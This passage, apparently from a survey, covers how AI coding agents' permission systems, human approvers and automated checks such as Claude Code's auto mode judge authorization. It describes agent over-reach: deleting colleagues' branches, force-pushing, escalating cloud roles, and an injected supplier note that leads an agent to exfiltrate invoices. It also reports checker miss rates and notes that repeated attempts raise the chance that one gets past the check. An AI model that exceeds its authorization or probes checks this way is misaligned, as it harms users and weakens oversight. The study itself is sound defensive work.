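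But the frequency of bad actions can't fully explain how often people catch them. Of those three studies, the one by Hossain and colleagues had the most frequent bad actions but the lowest catch rate, probably because they chose violations that tend to be hard to see in a plain prompt. In Yan's study, automated review raised the share of prompts that involved over-reach from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked a slightly smaller share of the over-reach. Perhaps frequency stops mattering once bad actions are common.

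The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, and players of the game knew they were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task when the prompts interrupted them. That is closer to how people normally use an agent, so 13.6% is probably a better guide than 60% to how people handle routine prompts, though neither is a good estimate for any particular user.

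### What people can see

Some bad actions look harmless when a person sees only the next step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the user sees nothing to object to in the request.

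They gave four groups of 20 people progressively more help.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

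In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but left the reviewer to notice the conflict. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Moving to this last version may have helped further, but after adjustment the estimated gain was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when violations are rare.

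Showing people the relevant facts doesn't help if they skip them. Players of Wauters's game most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script a project has stored under that name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. They missed three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

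Players seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked. They missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the machine, but 35.0% of attempts to read things outside the task, such as stored cloud credentials. They also blocked a routine command to delete old build output 45% of the time. That command starts with the same letters as a well-known one that erases a disk, but it only affects one folder that is easy to recreate.

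People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked an agent's code by running tests and inspecting the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence barely varied between tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Participants in all three groups of Yan's study also felt in control, including those who blocked the least.

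### What practitioners weigh

Software practitioners know that their attention varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look only at part of a request, such as the name of the file. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that when a delivery was due in three hours, they read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

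Practitioners mainly look for signs of risk and surprise. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Some are also more careful at work than on personal projects. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and over 80% are more willing to grant access when the agent works in an isolated environment or has clearly limited access. Most are less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that doesn't fit the task (67.3%).

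These shortcuts are sensible because they focus users' attention on actions that could do widespread damage. They fail when a dangerous action looks familiar, as "npm run analyze" does. Read-only access can also lead to harm if the agent reads a password and then uses it. The PocketOS agent found its access token by reading a file, and a user who is less careful about read requests would probably have allowed that step.

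Many practitioners also set firm limits. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrative control over a machine. It's hard to know how well people keep to these limits in practice, because the survey recorded what people say they do and probably attracted people with strong views about permissions. Players of Wauters's game approved about a third of the attempts to read credentials and other material outside the task, and Yan's participants approved many actions of kinds they had earlier ruled out.

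Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may just reflect fatigue or a deadline. (Whether a system may reuse past approvals is a question about how long an approval lasts.)

### Questions that get a careful answer

People seem to decide most carefully when a question is rare, concerns something they understand and gives them a real choice. A plan usually meets these conditions because it comes before the work starts, describes a result the user cares about, and can contain mistakes the user is able to recognize. A prompt to run a familiar command in the middle of a task meets none of these conditions.

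A user asked to approve a Git command that deletes every branch matching a search pattern would have to work out which branches match and who owns them. The agent or the permission system can do that work before it asks. It can then list the four branches to be deleted and point out that a colleague changed one of them yesterday, which gives the user something specific to consider.

Careful answers take time, though, as reviewers needed 33 seconds with the fullest version of Hossain and colleagues' prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day, so most would not keep reading every prompt that carefully. Better prompts can help only if rules, sandboxes or automated checks settle most actions without asking the developer.

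Removing harmless prompts may also make people more alert to the rest. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a filter removes 95% of the harmless ones, about one in 51 of the remaining prompts is dangerous. Visual search research suggests that people would then object more readily, although the results from Yan's automated review are a reason for caution. The filter also has to let the dangerous prompts through, because people can't refuse actions they aren't shown.

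Another option is to remind people what a dangerous request looks like. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. A permission system could similarly plant dangerous commands that never run and tell users when they miss one. This would also give an organization its own estimate of $r$, but it would add prompts for people who already see too many.

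Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires, while developers leave most of the burden of oversight to users. They want developers to support those skills as deliberately as they improve the agents. If they are right, someone who lets an agent handle routine work for a year may be less able to judge the rare command it refers to them.

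Although its automated check is the default, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with its own study if the reviewer knows in advance that the change matters and has time to examine it. The tester who approved a dangerous command as the fifty-first prompt of a session had neither that knowledge nor the time.

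## How does an automated check judge what the user authorized?

An automated permission check avoids the fatigue that affects human approvers, but it has to infer what the user authorized from a written record of the session. One example is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic published its design and first error rates in March 2026, and outside researchers have since tested it on requests that don't make clear what the agent may act on.

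### What the check receives

Before an action runs, Anthropic gives the checking model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. Anthropic first removes all the agent's prose and everything the tools returned. In the branch example, the model would receive "clean up old branches", the command that listed the branches on the server and the command to delete some of them. It wouldn't receive the list or the agent's reasons for thinking those branches were old.

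Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because it could persuade the checking model to approve an action it shouldn't. For example, an agent might wrongly write that a branch definitely belongs to it. Anthropic withholds tool outputs mainly because files and web pages can contain instructions planted by outsiders.

In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse on real cases of over-reach when the record included the agent's prose and the tool outputs. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. When the record contained only tool calls, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

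Withholding tool outputs also removes useful facts. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the check can't determine whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since added back a few facts. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, the model now receives the repository's current status. Before a code upload, it receives information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. But Git's status report wouldn't show who owns a branch on the server.

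Agents can also hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so a check that read only the subagent's record would treat them as fully authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the main agent delegates the work, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

### Rules for reading authorization

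The checking model follows a written template. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user authorized. The block rules cover actions such as permanently destroying data, weakening security, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The exceptions are narrow and cover actions such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

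Organizations can edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of systems the check trusts. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the check trusts only the working folder and the current project's configured remote copies by default. It blocks uploads to the company's other repositories until someone adds them to the list.

The check applies the same rules to everyone when it judges what a user authorized. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to make the fix, and a goal doesn't authorize every way of reaching it. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The check blocked the command because the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

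The rule that an agent's own choices are unauthorized also covers its choice of target. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster and picks the job with the most similar name. The user authorized a cancellation, but the agent chose the job, which might belong to someone else. Anthropic says the check should block the cancellation.

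It says the same about the branch deletion. The command is destructive and irreversible, so it matches a block rule, and no exception covers it. The user didn't say that the agent could delete anything on the server, and may have meant only local branches. The agent also chose the search pattern used to decide which branches were old.

A clearer request would settle only some of this. If the user had written "delete the merged branches on the server", the request would cover the action and the location. The check still couldn't confirm that the four branches in the command were merged, because this appears only in the output it doesn't receive.

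### Two stages and two kinds of error

The checking model reviews an action in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same record again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second runs only occasionally.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how each stage performed on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

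| | Harmless calls blocked | Over-reach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. More than half of the final misses were therefore dangerous actions that the model flagged in the quick stage and then approved in the reasoning stage.

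In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. A request for a cleanup isn't permission to overwrite history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The checking model found something resembling consent and didn't check whether it covered the damage this action could do.

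Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Reasoning may be part of the problem, since a model that searches harder for authorization has more chances to find a weak sign of it, but Anthropic didn't test that explanation.

The 17% is also imprecise. It is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out over-reach that nobody noticed.

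A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but most blocks could still be mistakes if over-reach is rare. With $u$, $f$ and $r$ defined as before, but for the check instead of a person, the share of blocks that are mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-u)f}{(1-u)f + ur}$$

Suppose one call in 1,000 is over-reach, $f$ is 0.004 and $r$ is 0.83. Then 83% of blocks would stop something harmless, even though the check works as well as Anthropic reported.

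Anthropic published further miss rates in August 2026, but they measure other things and don't update the 17% for ordinary over-reach. In the study that compared the check with human testers, the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which were meant to be obvious. On a set of artificial attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project.

### A test built on ambiguous requests

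Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not. Several of them also worked on UnderSpecBench, the experiment with 2,208 instructions. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, delete stored files or restart services. (It is not the same test as AM-Bench.)

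Some requests name the exact target, while others describe it, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812", or cover a range of tickets. For each request, an answer key lists the targets the agent may change, based on the ticket, the owner and the part of the system. Similar-looking targets that the agent may not change appear alongside the permitted ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model compared each action with the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of those judgments and agreed with 44.

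| Task | Unauthorized actions | Allowed | Authorized actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 17 (77%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Job cancellation | 32 | 17 (53%) | 57 | 6 (11%) |
| Stored-file cleanup | 84 | 78 (93%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Service restart | 4 | 3 (75%) | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| All tasks | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |
| Only actions the check reviewed | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |

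The last two rows differ because auto mode allows most edits inside the working folder without review, and 51 of the unauthorized actions were edits of that kind. They count against the product as a whole, but they don't measure the checking model's judgment because the model never reviewed them.

The model blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so in this test its decisions barely depended on whether the action was permitted. Agents finished 32.8% of tasks completely and safely with the check on, compared with 29.7% without it. Service restarts were the only type of task that improved, from 43.8% to 59.4%. Branch cleanup and job cancellation stayed the same, and stored-file cleanup got slightly worse.

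Anthropic claims the check would block its own branch example, "clean up old branches", but the check seems to do worse on the branch requests in AmPermBench. Many of those requests mention a ticket or an owner, so they look more like permission than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic's diagnosis would predict more misses in that situation.

Ji and colleagues also noticed that the check rarely flagged the deletion of a single, precisely named branch belonging to a coworker, while a command deleting several branches drew more scrutiny. They suspect that the check reacts to how broad an operation is and doesn't establish whether each target is permitted. The miss rate did fall from 94.4% for requests about a single named target to 77.6% for the broadest requests, but the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

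When a request concerned production or shared systems, the check blocked a larger share of both unauthorized and authorized actions. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

### Three products and the rules nobody stated

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, by Shimeng Yang and colleagues, reports a larger test from November 2026. The test covered newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a programming agent from Alibaba. Each product ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks with its own agent and check. An action counted as out of scope if any of its stated targets was not in the answer key's permitted set.

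Claude Code's check approved 54% of out-of-scope actions (13 of 24) and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Qwen Code's check approved 80% (28 of 35) and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% (78 of 84) and blocked 10%. As in the April test, none of the three checks blocked out-of-scope actions reliably more often than authorized ones. These figures are not a fair ranking of the products, because each check judged a different agent's actions.

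Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checks without running them, changing one condition at a time. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal to answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

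More facts about the targets didn't help much either. The researchers tested 143 out-of-scope and 84 authorized actions with the same procedure in ten model settings. The average miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when the models also received each target's current owner, status and other details. But false blocks fell from 25% to 16%.

The checks mostly lacked the rule that put an action out of scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, that rule appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so, and the check approved deleting someone else's.

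The researchers added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's files in the development area that belong to the "auth" component. They then ran each product's check on the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
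| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's abstract applies these miss rates to the 132 actions with unstated rules, but the detailed results cover all 143. Claude Code's starting rate is higher here than the 54% above because the check didn't decide consistently. It approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions over three rounds with the original requests.

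Misses and false blocks both fell, which is unusual. Making a check stricter normally reduces misses but adds false blocks, as happened with the stronger Claude model. A stated scope gave the checks a way to tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

The missing tool outputs began to matter once the checks had the rules. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, so a model that can't find out who owns the job can't apply a rule about whose jobs the agent may cancel. In the common procedure, the miss rate for job cancellations was 60% with the rules but no outputs, and 4% with both. Anthropic's decision to withhold outputs therefore seems to cause more misses when users have given precise limits.

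Codex's check also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. It rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

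Stating the scope produced the largest improvement, without any check involved. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

### Can a check be blamed for a rule it never received?

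If a restriction appears nowhere in the request or the outputs, a check that approves an action violating it hasn't misread anything. The approval counts as an error only against an answer key that the check had no access to. On this view, the 54% to 93% miss rates measure how much the requests left out, and it's unfair to call the misses failures of judgment.

But a check can detect that an instruction is incomplete without having the rule. If a user asks for stale files from a range of tickets and doesn't say whose, the agent has to choose. By Anthropic's own standard, that choice is unauthorized until the user confirms it. The check could have blocked the command and left the agent to ask the user.

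That would also delay a lot of legitimate work, because the authorized actions in these tasks often depended on the same kind of guess. A check that blocked everything in Claude Code's sample would have stopped 24 out-of-scope actions and 52 authorized ones, which means the agent was right about 68% of the time. At that rate, asking would still have been worthwhile. With the numbers from the branch example, a question that settles the matter would save 19 minutes on average and take one minute to answer. Ordinary requests contain far fewer traps than these, so a real user would benefit less from each question.

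The objection also treats all unstated rules alike. Nobody could guess that a cleanup should cover the "auth" component and leave out "billing", but most people would hesitate before deleting a colleague's files, even if nobody had told them to be careful. Yang and colleagues argue that knowing an object belongs to someone else rules it out only if the request is limited to the user's own objects. That is logically correct, but a careful assistant would treat another person's name on a file as a reason to ask. The models received such details in the common procedure and still missed 59% of out-of-scope actions, so at least part of the failure is due to the models.

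Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, but they didn't measure how often a system would have to ask or how much of the benefit of automation would remain.

### Why the published miss rates are so far apart

The miss rates published for auto mode differ widely, mostly because each test counts different things as errors.

| Test | Actions the check should have blocked | Missed |
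|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Over-reach that people noticed in real sessions | 17% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions on unauthorized targets after ambiguous requests, reviewed by the check | 70% of 91 |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% of 1,053 |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Actions on unauthorized targets after ambiguous requests | 54% of 24 |

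The actions in Anthropic's cases had already seemed wrong to a person, and many involved commands that look dangerous on their own, such as a force-push. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong commands may differ only in a branch name or job number, and the answer key defines which is right. A check that recognizes dangerous commands well could therefore do well on Anthropic's cases and badly on AmPermBench.

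The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Most calls in a normal working day are plainly harmless, such as running a test, so it isn't hard to block only 0.4% of them. The authorized actions in AmPermBench are deletions, cancellations and restarts, which a check could reasonably flag.

The apparent improvement from 70% in April to 54% in November may not be real. Different agents proposed the actions, and the November rate varied between 42% and 67% when the check judged the same actions again.

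These figures don't measure how often out-of-scope actions get through in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often agents propose them. In the November study, agents proposed an out-of-scope action for at most 3% of requests that named the target, but for between 31% and 75% of requests that gave only a range of tickets.

### What a stated purpose adds

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check, and with them the agent's reasons for choosing an action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested whether a short statement of purpose would help. A stronger model planned each task and a smaller one controlled what ran. They used 96 of the AmPermBench requests, leaving out branch cleanup, and compared three arrangements:

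- In blind review, the small model received the user's words, a record of earlier calls and the proposed command, much as auto mode does.
- In review with a purpose, it also received the planner's stated goal and a word-for-word quotation from the user, which ordinary code checked for accuracy.
- With an intent contract, the planner had no tools. It submitted a goal of up to 100 words, a quotation and some limits, and the small model wrote the command itself.

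Stating a purpose reduced unauthorized changes, in large part because the agent made fewer changes of any kind. With a stated purpose, it made unauthorized changes in 2 runs, compared with 10 of 96 under blind review. It made changes of any kind in only 9 runs, compared with 20 under blind review, and safely completed 7 tasks instead of 10.

Many runs had stalled because the requests contained terms such as "workbench lane" that nothing in the system explained, so the researchers added a sentence saying which part of the system the term referred to. The requests still didn't make clear which objects the user meant.

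| Arrangement, 96 clarified requests | Completed safely | Runs that changed anything | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, no review | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Blind review | 32 | 58 | 25 |
| Review with a purpose | 19 | 37 | 18 |
| Intent contract | 35 | 64 | 29 |

The difference in unauthorized changes between the two kinds of review was no longer statistically significant. In every arrangement, 40% to 49% of the runs that made any change altered a wrong target. All of these errors came from requests about a range of tickets.

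The planner had already made its mistake when it decided which objects the request covered. It then stated a purpose that matched that choice and supported it with a real quotation from the user. The small model couldn't look at the system, so it had nothing to check the choice against. Telling the model that wrote the commands to decline when unsure didn't help. Unauthorized changes occurred in 30 runs with that instruction and 29 without it.

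These results are only weak evidence against Anthropic's worry that explanations might win approval for bad actions. The reviewer that received a purpose declined 154 proposals, while the one without it declined 89. The evidence is weak because the planners weren't trying to mislead anyone and the reviewers had instructions to decline any command they couldn't understand.

Intent contracts had two other advantages. All 181 objects changed under the contracts appeared by name in the goal that led to the change, so a person could find the errors by comparing the contracts with the request. Contracts also worked better when the planner mixed unrequested work into a task. In one set of small tests, they completed the user's part in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for review with a purpose. A reviewer has to accept or refuse a whole command, while the model that writes the command can leave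 out the unauthorized part. Contracts were slower, taking a median of 210 seconds per clarified task compared with 74 for blind review.

A statement of scope records what the user allows, while a stated purpose records what the agent thinks the user wants. Wrong targets remained common after Wang and colleagues clarified one term. When Yang and colleagues stated every relevant limit, their agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

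### Writing the limits down

The wording of a check's general rules matters too. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested rules such as "permanently deletes data" on 2,643 artificial tool calls. Most of the models tested were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product of this kind.

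Each rule began as a one-sentence definition. Beno then added examples and counterexamples. A counterexample to permanent deletion, for instance, might be moving a file to the trash. These additions increased hazard detection on all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms on 21. For Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product, the share of hazards detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

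Short definitions caused so many interruptions partly because the check applied 23 rules to each action, and a false alarm on any one of them could trigger an interruption. Three strong models did about as well when Beno wrote the same boundaries as ordinary paragraphs, so the added information probably mattered more than the format. The comparison favours the longer rules because the labels followed the fuller boundaries, so some "errors" under the short definitions may have been reasonable readings of a vague sentence.

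These rules identify hazards, but a hazardous action may be what the user wants. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested authorization itself by keeping an action the same and changing only the evidence that someone had permitted it. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A check that always approved refunds, or always refused them, would be wrong half the time.

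Two of the eight systems tested were right in all 160 cases. The others varied widely, and one that screens for harmful content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. So some current models can apply a permission correctly when given the policy and the evidence, at least in short, self-contained cases. The AmPermBench results are poor largely because the checks had no such policy to apply.

Adding another reviewer is a poor substitute. On 1,215 requests based on formal access policies, the best single model made one wrong approval. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but also rejected 171 requests that the policies allowed. Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks occurred because a model failed to give a usable decision. One small model, asked for a detailed structured answer, failed this way in about three quarters of cases. Each failure stopped the action just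 as a refusal would, so counting blocks alone would have made that model look safe.

For the branch request, a useful statement of scope might be "delete only merged branches that I created, only on my own machine, and keep anything named release". This takes a few seconds to type, but the user has to think of the action, the owner, the location and the exception. Yang and colleagues copied their statements from the answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. Nobody has yet shown how well the checks would do with the partial statements that busy people write.

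## Which prevails when a person's answer and an automated decision differ?

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the automated check was right in nearly every disagreement with a tester. It did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, blocking about a third of the authorized actions it reviewed. A user who knew which branches or jobs they meant would have been right to overrule those blocks. Because neither the person nor the check is always right, products set an order in which rules, checks and people decide.

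### One command through Claude Code

Anthropic documents a fixed order of steps for deciding whether an agent in auto mode may take an action, such as running a Git command that deletes a branch from the server. The first step that applies determines the outcome.

Standing rules apply first. According to Anthropic, "never" rules apply before "ask" rules, and "ask" rules before "allow" rules, however specific each one is. Git deletes server branches with a push, so a "never" rule for "git push" commands would stop the deletion even if a narrower "allow" rule permitted it. An "ask" rule would show a permission prompt, so the person would decide instead of the automated check. But these rules match the text of a command, so they wouldn't catch the same push written as "git -C . push".

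If no rule matches, the branch deletion goes to the checking model, because it is neither a read-only action nor an edit in the working folder. The checking model has an order of its own in Anthropic's configuration guide:

1. Hard blocks cover actions such as sending private data to outsiders. Neither exceptions nor the user's words can lift them.
2. Soft blocks cover other destructive or risky actions.
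3. Written exceptions lift the soft blocks they match.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any remaining soft block.

The user could therefore allow the deletion by asking for that branch to be deleted from the server. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name a branch. A refusal needs less detail, since "don't push" blocks even pushes that the default rules would allow.

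If Claude Code recognizes a command to delete the user's home folder or another critical folder, it asks the person in the terminal, normally without consulting the checking model. It refuses the command if the person doesn't answer within two minutes, and no "allow" rule can approve it. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

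### Why auto mode suspends broad "allow" rules

Because rules take effect before the check, an "allow" rule for every Python command would let the agent run almost anything without review. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow all shell commands, any use of an interpreter, or the scripts that package managers run. Those scripts include the one run by "npm run analyze", the command that players of Wauters's game missed most often.

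The user approved these commands in advance, and auto mode overrides that approval. Anthropic says many people wrote such rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. A rule written to avoid interruptions is weak evidence that the user also wants to avoid a check that rarely interrupts, so suspending the rule seems reasonable. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

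Narrow rules, such as one for "npm test", stay in effect. They can still let a harmful argument through, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every "allow" rule for shell commands. Anthropic also admits that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

### How firm the limits are

| What stops the action in Claude Code | How the user can still get it done |
|---|---|
| Soft block | Name the action and its dangerous detail in a message |
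| Hard block | Leave auto mode and approve the prompt, or run the command by hand |
| Deletion of a critical folder | Answer the prompt in time, or run the command by hand |
| The user's own "never" rule | Change the rule, since changing the mode isn't enough |
| An organization's "never" rule | Ask an administrator to change it |

A hard block limits what can happen in auto mode, but a user can leave that mode with a keystroke. The block is therefore much better at protecting users from approvals they give hastily or are tricked into giving than at restraining a determined user.

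On a computer without an organization's settings or login, an installed extension called a mod can approve even a call that a "never" rule forbids.

In Codex, the reviewing agent checks only actions that already need approval, such as those that would leave the sandbox. Under a policy OpenAI documented in mid-2026, the reviewer denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorized them and no deny rule matches.

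According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, a user can select a denied action from a list and approve one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

In both products, a model usually judges whether the person's approval is specific enough. It can misread a precise approval as too vague, or accept one that is too vague. A permission prompt avoids this problem because the software acts directly on the answer, but people often answer prompts carelessly.

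*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an automated review in Amazon's programming tool Kiro that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it isn't sure. This is close to what the decision theory recommends, but it works only if the model can tell when it is unsure. A model that accepted weak evidence of consent, as Anthropic's check often did, might approve an action without asking.

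### What happens after a block

A block doesn't usually end the task. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, and Codex gives a similar instruction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary, and the reviewer denied seven of those. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

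If auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

These limits matter because every attempt is another chance for the check to fail. Suppose it misses 17% of over-reach, as Anthropic reported in March, and judges each attempt independently. An agent that tried three ways of doing the same unauthorized thing would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tried 20 would have a 98% chance. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower.

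A run of blocks can also mean that the check is wrong. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks context about the user's systems. One such gap can cause three false blocks in a row, which would almost never happen by chance at the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic reported for ordinary work. A good reason to involve a person is that they can supply the missing context.

In March 2026, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to its current documentation, the agent instead keeps working without running the blocked action. A long job can therefore finish its harmless parts, but repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that keeps trying. Unattended runs now start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and Claude Code denies any call that would need a person's approval.

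These choices differ in how much attention they need from the person. An "ask" rule works only if the person reads the prompt, and participants in Yan's experiment approved most of the over-reach that their own "ask" rules referred to them. The prompt after three blocks is more likely to be read because it is rare and follows visible warnings, but someone still has to be at the keyboard. The countdown works when the user is away because it treats silence as a no. Codex's interruption also works when nobody is watching, because the turn stays stopped until someone returns.

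### Whose yes counts?

Several people may help decide whether an agent can take an action. In Claude Code, an organization's settings take precedence over the user's, and a "never" rule from any level overrides an "allow" rule from any other. Soldani notes that users can unset all of these controls except a policy managed by the organization.

Project files can also restrict an agent more easily than they can give it permission. Their "never" and "ask" rules apply immediately, but their "allow" rules apply only after the user has trusted the folder. The checking model ignores exceptions stored in the project, because otherwise anyone who could edit the project could authorize the agent.

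A developer can write a personal exception that lifts a soft block set by the organization, so organizations can misjudge how firm their rules are. An administrator who wants a prohibition that developers can't lift needs a "never" rule or a hard block.

Other people's property is harder to protect. If the user names a colleague's branch and asks the agent to delete it, the request is explicit, and the automated check cannot reliably determine whose branch it is. The colleague's best protection is a branch protection rule on the server, which can block the deletion even if the user and the check have both approved it.

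Delegation can also make a vague request look precise. If the user says "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete eleven named branches from the server, the subagent's record contains an instruction specific enough to lift a soft block. Anthropic's check at delegation is meant to catch this.

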